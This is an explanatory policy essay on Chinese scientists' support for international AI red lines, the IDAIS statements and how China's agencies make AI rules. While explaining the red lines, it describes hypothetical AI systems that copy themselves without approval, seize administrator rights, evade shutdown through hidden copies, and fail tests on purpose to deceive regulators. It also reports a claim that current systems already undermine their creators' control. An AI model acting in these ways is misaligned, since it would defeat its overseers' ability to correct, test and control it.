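# Chinese scientists' support for AI red lines and their influence on state policy

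## What AI red lines are and who makes AI policy in China

Since 2023, some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed international statements asking governments to forbid certain things in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The most prominent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues in Beijing and agreed on a statement proposing five "red lines" for AI. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023. But the Communist Party and the ministries write China's rules, not scientists, which raises the question of whether the scientists' support for limits indicates anything about what the state will do.

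Senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, as Matt Sheehan notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, observes that company executives often dominate the American debate, while academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. But Chinese officials also warn about AI for reasons of their own, and may want quite different policies from those the scientists want. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Meanwhile, the government was dismissing American calls to slow the technology down, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*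 (2026).

### The basic terms

A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system may have, whatever its benefits. One of the five in the Beijing statement would ban systems that copy themselves without human approval. A company could not justify such a system by citing its medical uses. Most existing Chinese AI rules instead allow an activity under certain conditions. For example, a firm may offer synthetic video if it labels the result.

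Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT qualified in late 2022 but no longer does. A face-recognition turnstile has never qualified, however well it works, because it does only one thing.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. For example, a program on rented servers might keep running from copies its operators cannot find after they try to switch it off. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it cannot draft a contract or plan a military campaign.

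Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper about it in 2021. He and his coauthors described a general-purpose system that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan points out that foreign researchers had already made similar arguments. The paper mattered because Gao sits on high-level science advisory bodies and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group.

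### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official can use it without specifying which one is meant. English speakers usually distinguish AI safety, which deals with systems that malfunction or escape control, from security, which deals with attackers, spies and enemies of the state.

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, told the Politburo in 2018 that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Qiao-Franco and van Beek, in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025), take *anquan* here to cover both national security and the proper working of the technology. Sheehan thinks that for years the leaders who repeated this phrase meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not technical safety. On that reading, "controllable" has little to do with what the scientists mean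 by loss of control.

The ambiguity also appears in binding rules. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion must file an *anquan* self-assessment with the government. The authorities wanted it mainly to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights, though a foreign reader might take it for a test of dangerous capabilities. Chen's 2026 essay is even further from the scientists' concerns. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours, and called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".

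Official translations do not reliably settle the word's meaning. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) caution in their *China x AI Reference list* that the English versions of Chinese government documents sometimes differ meaningfully from the originals. It is safer to interpret the word by looking at the risks listed beside it, the agency that issued the document, and what companies must do as a result.

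### The Party, the State Council and the ministries

The Party's top bodies set the direction of policy. Its Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, issues the broad policy documents. The Politburo, with some two dozen members, and its smaller Standing Committee lead the Party between Central Committee meetings. Xi heads all three. Their guidance on AI is usually general. In December 2020, for example, the Central Committee published a long list of legal problems to address by 2025 that included two AI applications, deepfakes and the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online.

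The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, turns policy direction into national plans. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but gave no concrete measures for getting there. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call such documents aspirational "wish lists". Ministries then fill in the detail. For example, a 2025 State Council document launched the "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy, and on 2 December 2026 a group of authorities led by the housing ministry issued guidelines under it for using AI to run cities, as Xinhua reported in *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026).

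The State Council can issue regulations on its own authority, but a law must pass the legislature, the National People's Congress. China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council included a draft AI law in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, and two groups of scholars published full proposed texts. But the legislature's plan for 2025 listed no AI law, according to Wagner and colleagues.

Five bodies below the State Council or beside it matter most for the scientists' proposals:

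- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) belongs to both the Party and the state. Its core business is control of online content, and it wrote the first binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the technology industry and also regulates it. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, and the authorities were organising ethics reviews of AI in several cities, a vice minister said in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
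- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research. In 2019 it set up an expert committee on AI governance, made up of officials and scholars, which two years later published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, takes part in AI policy where it touches its own field.
- The Ministry of State Security runs intelligence and counter-espionage. It did not sign the early algorithm rules, but Chen published his call for a system of AI risk control in the CAC's own magazine.

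These bodies compete, so a scientist who persuades one of them has not persuaded the whole government. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that MOST and the MIIT generally favour looser rules, because they exist to advance technology, while the CAC favours stricter ones. Their relative influence shifts with the leadership's priorities. A public backlash against some use of AI tends to strengthen the bodies that want stricter rules, while slow growth or foreign competition strengthens those that want looser ones.

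### How a rule gets made

Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) gives the most detailed reconstruction of the process. It traces the terms and provisions of finished regulations back to their sources and describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a need for policy. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine whether officials see a problem and what kind of problem they see. Third, scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies write the rule. Proposals move back and forth between the layers rather than in one direction.

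Academics enter mainly in the third layer. In Sheehan's account, they had considerable freedom to shape policy there because AI was new and technical, and few entrenched interests had formed around it. No proposal that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes is considered, but Xi did not appear to be managing the AI rules himself. State media often describe him as directing policy in other fields but did not do so for these rules, and the texts lacked the uncompromising tone of his known interventions.

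For the last layer, Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) gives the sequence that the CAC appears to have followed for its rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus takes the lead and consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. Most only comment, but some draft passages themselves. This is the academics' most direct way in.
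2. The bureau sends its text round the rest of the CAC, and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes a draft for comment. Academics can intervene again here, along with companies and ordinary citizens.
4. The ministries see a revised version.
5. The CAC issues the final rule, often with other ministries as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in enforcing it.

Chinese regulators can move from draft to final rules within months. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and signed the final version that December with the MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator.

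Experts can also influence policy outside this sequence. Ministries commission research reports from universities, and an expert can send advice upward in the hope of a *pishi* (批示), a written comment in which a senior official endorses a submission or tells subordinates to act on it. Qiao-Franco and van Beek list both among the routes by which people outside government shape policy, though neither leaves much public record.

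In one case, academic research contributed to a rule. Sociologists including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences spent years studying food-delivery riders for two companies whose algorithms set the riders' routes, deadlines and pay. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for an exposé of riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet the deadlines. Public anger followed, and in July 2021 the State Council called on the platforms to improve their algorithms. The CAC's draft a month later contained protections for workers. Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted those provisions.

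A ban on dangerous frontier systems would be a harder test. The riders' case involved visible harm and public fury, to which the CAC is unusually sensitive because it monitors online discussion. China has so far had no comparable scandal over loss of control. Sheehan's sequence also describes rules about online content, the CAC's core area, and in 2023 he doubted that the agency could keep leading AI regulation once it moved on to frontier research.

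### What influence would mean

Nobody can observe what the state would have done without the scientists, so their influence on policy is hard to establish. Shared wording is weak evidence of it, as the history of the term "deep synthesis" shows. The technology company Tencent promoted the term in a May 2020 report because it sounded less sinister than "deepfake". No state media outlet had used it before, but by January 2022 it was in the title of a CAC draft. Even with such a distinctive phrase, Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent had lobbied for it or regulators had simply picked it up. "Human control" is a far more common phrase, so its appearance in both a scientists' statement and a Party document is even weaker evidence of influence.

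Four other explanations could account for a match between scientists' red lines and state policy. Officials may have reached the view themselves. The party has always wanted control over information and technology, so it probably didn't need scientists to persuade it that uncontrollable AI is bad. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the swings in policy since 2017 to the competing aims of control and growth, and to how strong China's leaders believed their technology and economy to be. If these factors fully explain policy, it should tighten and loosen with the leaders' confidence, regardless of what scientists sign. MOST's committee called for human control of AI in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, but scholars sat on that committee, so the dates don't show whether the idea came from officials or scientists.

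The ideas may also have come from abroad. Nearly every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and officials can read foreign governments' papers and laboratories' safety policies without the scientists' help. But the scientists may have brought the ideas to China. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that Chinese academics and entrepreneurs meet their foreign counterparts more often than officials do, and think this helps explain why Chinese and foreign rules converge. In that case, the scientists had influence only if the ideas would otherwise have arrived later, in weaker form, or not at all.

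It is harder to rule out selection, in which officials who want tighter rules pick advisers who want them too. The head of a CAC bureau may rely on experts he or she already knows, and which scholars get a hearing depends partly on which bureau drafts the rules. A committee seat is therefore good evidence that an adviser has access to officials, but only weak evidence that the adviser persuaded them. The evidence of persuasion would be stronger if an adviser had argued for something the ministry at first opposed and the ministry had then changed its text.

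Finally, the state may find the scientists useful in diplomacy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they feared other countries would exclude China from international rule-making. Sheehan observes that signing kept China in those discussions, whether or not its leaders shared the declaration's concerns. Respected professors who talk about global AI safety could serve the same purpose. Warnings in speeches to foreigners, with no change in domestic rules, would fit this explanation well, but a binding domestic rule that slowed Chinese companies or cost them money would not.

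## The 2024 Beijing statement on red lines

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing warned that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" through misuse or loss of control. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do, and proposed ways for governments to enforce the bans. Several of the rules they asked for would cost Chinese companies money, and such rules would be hard to explain as mere diplomacy.

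The Chinese version has a different title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. That title doesn't mention red lines, and it contains *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so an official who saw only the title could think the document was about security.

### The meeting of 10 and 11 March

The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) ran the meeting. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, was then a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. BAAI is a research institute whose founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, and current chairman, Huang Tiejun, both took part. The foreign participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who, like Andrew Yao, have won the Turing Award.

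The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), outlines the two-day meeting, held at a hotel beside the Summer Palace. The meeting was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. On the first day the scientists presented their research on AI safety, discussed how governments might regulate AI, and worked on the statement. On the second day they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The scientists presented the red lines and talked about existential risk, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

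That last claim comes from the organisers, who did not name or quote any officials or say which ministries were present. It is therefore unclear whether anyone who writes rules was enthusiastic. AI Safety in China covered the text and its signatories a few weeks later without mentioning the officials' reaction. The newsletter also covered a keynote speech on AI governance that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, gave on 24 March, and found no new official position in it. Officials would probably have been polite to famous scientists whatever they thought of the proposal. The meeting is decent evidence of access, since senior people came to hear the case for red lines, but the reported enthusiasm adds little.

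### The five red lines

The signatories offered the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and compared the task to the Cold War cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. They called the list incomplete and promised to add to it at later dialogues. Each line is only a sentence or two long, and the statement defines none of the terms a regulator would have to rely on.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. An agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) would clearly breach it by renting a server with its operator's money and installing itself there unasked. But because the wording is "able to", a system could breach the line without ever making a copy. This also makes a breach hard to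 establish. A model is a set of files, and an agent that can run ordinary commands on the machine holding those files can copy them. Whether it is "able" to do so therefore depends on the company's passwords and permissions as well as on the model, and a regulator would have to inspect both.

The red line on **power seeking** prohibits AI systems from acting to "unduly increase" their own power and influence. It covers only actions, so a system that could take over a network but never tries to would comply. An agent that gave itself administrator rights after its operator had refused them would violate it. Most cases would be less clear, because the statement sets no standard for "unduly". An agent that trades shares well ends up controlling more money, and one that asks for more computing power may simply need it. A regulator could treat any power the operator has not authorised as undue,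 but that would not prevent an operator from authorising too much.

**Assisting weapon development.** The signatories would forbid AI that makes "actors" substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They did not specify a baseline for "substantially". A chatbot's explanation of a nerve agent may help a trained chemist little and a student a great deal. One way to measure this would be to give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use the model, and treat a large enough gap in their results as a breach, though someone would have to set the threshold.

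The conventions bind states, not AI systems, so the signatories presumably meant that an AI system should not do what the conventions forbid states to do. The word "actors" is more awkward for Beijing, because the sentence makes no exception for governments. Read literally, it would bar China's own nuclear weapons designers from using any AI that substantially helped them.

**Cyberattacks.** AI must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A system would breach this red line if it could break into a hospital's network and lock its records after a user only named the hospital. Helping a criminal who made each decision himself would not be a breach, however large the loss, because the system would not be acting autonomously. The statement gives no figure for "serious", though a loss that would ruin a village bank could be minor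 for a national one.

This red line also covers skills that defenders want. Zhipu, a Beijing company whose chief executive signed the statement, has worked with Chinese security teams to find flaws in real software with its models. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (可, 2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, reports that the company's founder said on a results call that they had found 2,436 flaws by August 2026, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Finding a flaw is not an attack, but many attacks start with one, so a regulator would have to test how much further such models could go on their own.

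**Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross any of the other four lines. A system that recognised a hacking test, failed it on purpose and later hacked real targets would breach this line if it could do so reliably. The line doesn't cover ordinary falsehoods, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, because they don't mislead anyone about dangers such as weapons or self-copying. A single successful deception wouldn't breach it either, and the signatories didn't specify how often a system must deceive to do so "consistently". Compliance is harder to measure here than for the other lines, because a system that fooled its examiners every time would appear to comply.

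The red lines are vague enough that an official can endorse a ban on AI that "unduly" gains power without forbidding any product on sale. China could still adopt them, since ministries could fill in the detail. A numerical limit, a test or a penalty in a Chinese rule would be much better evidence of acceptance than similar wording.

### What enforcement would require of the Chinese state

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI on their territory and stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. Chinese companies already file *anquan* self-assessments, which give the state part of the system it would need, but whether a company must file depends on its algorithm's effect on the public. Registering training runs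 would cover models before they had any users, including those a company meant to use only internally. The state would have to set a threshold, find a way to check how much computing power companies were using, and give some agency the power to halt a run.

Chinese legal scholars were already considering similar measures. On 16 March 2024, five days after the meeting ended, a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published one of the two scholars' proposals for a national AI law. The proposal runs to 96 articles, so its drafters can hardly have taken the idea from the Beijing meeting. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the government would register "critical AI systems", a category that included foundation models (large general-purpose models) above an unspecified size, and developers would have to test these systems every year. The proposal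 exempted free open-source models, whose files no agency can recall once a company has published them. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so the register would have missed much of what the signatories wanted governments to see.

The signatories proposed using access to global markets to press countries to adopt rules aligned with a global standard. An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the standard, and market access would depend on the result. This is probably the most demanding of the proposals for Beijing, which would have to let outsiders judge Chinese regulation. A bad result could shut every Chinese AI company out of foreign markets, including those that had done nothing wrong. The signatories did not specify who would carry out the audit, which would matter a good deal to Beijing because it generally prefers to work through the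 United Nations. In return, American rules would have to pass the same audit.

Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, much as a drug company must show that a product is safe before selling it. To run such a system, the Chinese state would need experts who could tell good evidence from bad. It would also have to be willing to hold back a product from a company it was promoting, which could be awkward for the MIIT. The signatories recognised that the tests were not ready, and called for methods of measuring each line to be developed before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross it.

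Finally, the signatories asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety. That same week, the National Natural Science Foundation of China announced an AI grant programme offering 25 grants of 800,000 yuan and six of 3 million. The total was 38 million yuan (about $5 million), so a third would have been nearly 13 million. The programme had a heading for safety or security problems, but AI Safety in China pointed out that the topics under it were mainly problems such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so whether that money counts towards the third depends on which meaning the signatories intended.

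The share would be a heavy expense for a company. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to 可. A third of that is about 710 million yuan, roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue in the same period.

Not all the signatories pressed for a third. Later in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang publicly suggested at least 10 or 15%, because AI could lead to human extinction. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, another signatory, had also called for a minimum below a third. AI Safety in China still found it promising that either of them would argue for a potentially controversial position in his own name. The lower figures may better reflect what the two men expected officials to accept. They also show that scientists who sign a joint statement do not necessarily argue for every clause at home.

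### Who signed

The organisers list 25 signatories of the Beijing statement, 13 of them from China. AI Safety in China counted 24 at the time, so one person may have signed later.

| Group | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|
| Academics (5) | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan (Tsinghua University); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
| Former diplomat (1) | Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs |
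| Institute heads (3) | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (founding chairman, chairman and director of BAAI) |
| Company people (4) | Zhang Peng (chief executive of Zhipu); Li Hang (head of research at ByteDance); Tian Tian (chief executive of RealAI); Edward Tian (founder of the investment firm China Broadband Capital) |

The groups overlap somewhat. Huang is also a professor at Peking University, for example, and Ya-Qin Zhang used to be president of the technology company Baidu. Nearly half of the 13 signatories come from two institutions. All three institute heads are from BAAI, which co-hosted the meeting, and another three signatories are from Tsinghua. No serving Chinese official signed, and neither did anyone from Alibaba or Tencent.

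The company signatures are the most surprising, because these signatories would have to follow the rules. AI Safety in China noted that Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks, and that the statement had no binding requirements. Signing it in March 2024 therefore did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any concrete safety measure. Zhipu's later plans are a better test of how much the red line on self-improvement would restrain a company whose chief executive had signed the statement.

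### Zhipu's "fully self-training" model

In September 2026 Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, raised about $5 billion and explained to the Hong Kong stock exchange how it would spend the money. The filing used the term "Fully Self Training", and 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the company's definition. The next generation of GLM, Zhipu's family of models, will train in environments that the previous generation has built, forming a closed loop of recursive self-improvement. The loop has three parts:

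- Models produce their own training data, partly by playing against each other. Automatic rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks filter the results.
- Agents collect real-world tasks and turn them into training exercises. They attempt the tasks themselves, write the programs that check the answers, and work out whether each task is solvable.
- Models help write and tune the software that trains and runs them.

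About 60% of the proceeds, or HK$23.5 billion, will go to the next model, the self-training system and the computing power for both.

On 17 September, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, described a first result. Engineers needed to run a model called GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. An agent driven by GLM-5.3 did most of the work, and within two weeks the system was handling about three times as much traffic as at first. Tang also said that each task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successors (吕, 2026, *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*). He wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement, though the smallest version of the loop already existed. People still set the goals, build the feedback environment and review every high-risk change, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

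That result did not cross the red line. People had approved the project and were helping with it, and the agent made a model cheaper to run, not more intelligent.

The full plan is harder to judge because the answer depends largely on what "approval" means. If it is enough for a board to fund the programme and for engineers to start each training run, Zhipu complies with the red line. But so would any other company that decided to build a self-improving system, and the line would rule out only systems that were already outside their owners' control. If people must approve each improvement, Zhipu may already be violating it. Tang promised human review for high-risk changes, which suggests that some other changes are made without review. Spot checks also imply that no person looks at most of the training data.

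The signatories asked for human "assistance" as well as approval, so read literally, a system that could improve itself with permission but without help would breach the line. One aim of Zhipu's plan is to stop relying entirely on people to label data, which would reduce that help. People will still buy the chips, choose the goals and design much of the feedback, but the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough.

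On the most natural reading, the plan as Zhipu describes it does not cross the red line, because people start each generation and can decline to start the next. But it moves steadily closer to the line, and the signatories did not say when a company should stop. Tang did not sign the Beijing statement, but he did sign its successor, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice in September 2024. Under that statement, frontier developers must demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. The published definition of "Fully Self Training" includes human spot checks but no such demonstration, and neither statement is legally binding.

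*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that month, mainly added vision and better coding, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The Chinese press expects GLM-6.0 to be the self-trained generation.

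Foreign competitors are doing similar things. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reported at the end of November that the head of Google's AI laboratory attributed its recent progress partly to AI systems that help improve their successors. If a Chinese regulator adopted the strict reading and stopped Zhipu, Google could continue. The signatories' market-access rule was meant to address this problem, but no government has adopted it.

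## Other international statements Chinese scientists have signed

The Beijing statement is one of at least ten international appeals on AI that Chinese scientists have signed since 2023. The mildest is a one-sentence warning, and the most demanding would prohibit superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety further back, to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

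### Warnings and research agendas

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no specific action. The official list of signatories includes Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who continued to build frontier models after signing.

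The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting in May 2026, is about as undemanding, because a company can join it without accepting limits on its products. Singapore organised the meeting to attract public and private investment in safety research. The listed participants include Xiao Yajun of Huawei and Pan Xudong of Fudan University in Shanghai. Nobody from Huawei signed any of the four IDAIS statements of 2023 to 2025.

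### Rules for developers

The fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced the narrowest of the dialogues' statements. It deals almost entirely with people who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories warned that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states once had. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability above which a model must be tested and may have its release delayed. A legal agreement would make these rules binding. They also proposed identity checks for users of the most dangerous models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

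The delays would matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The proposal could therefore burden Chinese companies, which give away many of their models, more than it would burden OpenAI. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

In other ways the London text is easier for Beijing to accept than the 2024 statement. The threats it describes come from "non-state actors", whereas the earlier ban on helping "actors" to design weapons made no exception for governments. The full text, which Zhang's institute published in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), does not contain the words "red line" and mentions loss of control only near the end, as a future risk. The signatories may have narrowed their demands to what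 governments might accept, or they may have thought hacking had become the most urgent problem.

The Venice statement of September 2024 called for more oversight, including an AI safety authority in each country. Before releasing a model above a set threshold, a developer would have to give that authority a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check it. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that the national authorities would also meet to agree on incident reporting and on "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the statement, shows that the signatories kept the idea of making market access depend on compliance with global standards.

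*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article published in Science in May 2024, went further in one respect. It called for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Its 25 authors included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist now at Fudan. Writing an article takes more commitment than signing a statement, but with so many authors it is hard to know who argued for what.

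The signatories of the first IDAIS statement met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They proposed red lines without specifying them, and wanted anyone running a system that crossed one to be required to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The demand that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety also dates from this meeting. The four signatories from Chinese institutions were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang.

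The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the Oxford statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese is stronger in at least two places. In English, AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, but in Chinese it "will" (将). In the English version, developers should satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross the red lines. In the Chinese version, they should do this to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence.

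### What the Shanghai statement added

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Oxford signatories had warned that future systems might escape human control, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies.

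Capability and propensity are different problems. A model that can mislead its testers may never do so unless someone tells it to, and its developer can try to block such instructions. A model that tends to mislead them without being told is harder to deal with, because its good behaviour in a test might not continue after release. Yao had made a similar point a month earlier, when he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark in a collection of Chinese statements on AI risk. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.)

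IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the signatories' three demands. Developers should have to test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design. And countries should agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

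The important addition to the red lines was the word "verifiable." An inspector could check whether a model copies itself to another machine in a sealed test environment, but could not check whether it had "unduly" increased its power, the Beijing statement's wording, without first defining "unduly." The evidence of deception makes such tests less reliable, though, which may be why the signatories also wanted monitoring after release.

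Fifteen people from Chinese institutions signed in Shanghai, more than at Oxford, Beijing or Venice. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). No other signatories on any of the lists are as close to a ministry. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting but didn't sign, although two of the lab's researchers did.

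### The Global Call and its deadline

Two months later, during the UN General Assembly, a group of organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

The Call doesn't specify the red lines. Its organisers give examples without endorsing them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One example is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which China and the United States already accept in principle. Another is a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. This second ban would be awkward for many Chinese officials, although the organisers point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, have adopted it. A Chinese scientist could sign the Call without taking a position on surveillance.

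Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue all signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Other individual signatories include Tang Jie of Zhipu, Huang Tiejun of BAAI, two more Tsinghua academics, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. BAAI, Zhipu and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng heads, signed as organisations. At the Beijing meeting, Zhipu's chief executive had signed but the company had not, so the company was now more committed, at least on paper.

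As of early December 2026, governments have not reached an agreement of this kind, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. At the UN General Assembly in September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Most leading AI developers are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out much of what worried the signatories. American opposition alone would have been enough to prevent an agreement by the deadline, whatever Beijing's position, so missing it would be weak evidence about whether Chinese officials listen to their scientists.

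### Pauses and prohibitions

The most demanding statements ask developers to stop building something. The first was an open letter of 22 March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zeng signed it and explained why to Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily. He said companies were all rushing into large models but few talked about preventing the risks, and a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He didn't think six months was enough to work out the answers, but thought it was better than not preparing at all. He also thought the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

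Zeng was criticising companies in general, but a pause would have done Chinese companies very little harm. None of them had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so they could have spent the six months catching up. Even a Chinese official who cared only about competition with America could have supported the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is harder to explain that way. The institute, an American non-profit that had also organised the pause letter, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who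 says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view it only asks for adequate safety measures. But the prohibition has no end date, and would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

In China, the first condition would effectively give scientists a veto, which the Party has not offered them. The second would require some measure of public opinion, and the CAC would control much of the online discussion that might provide it.

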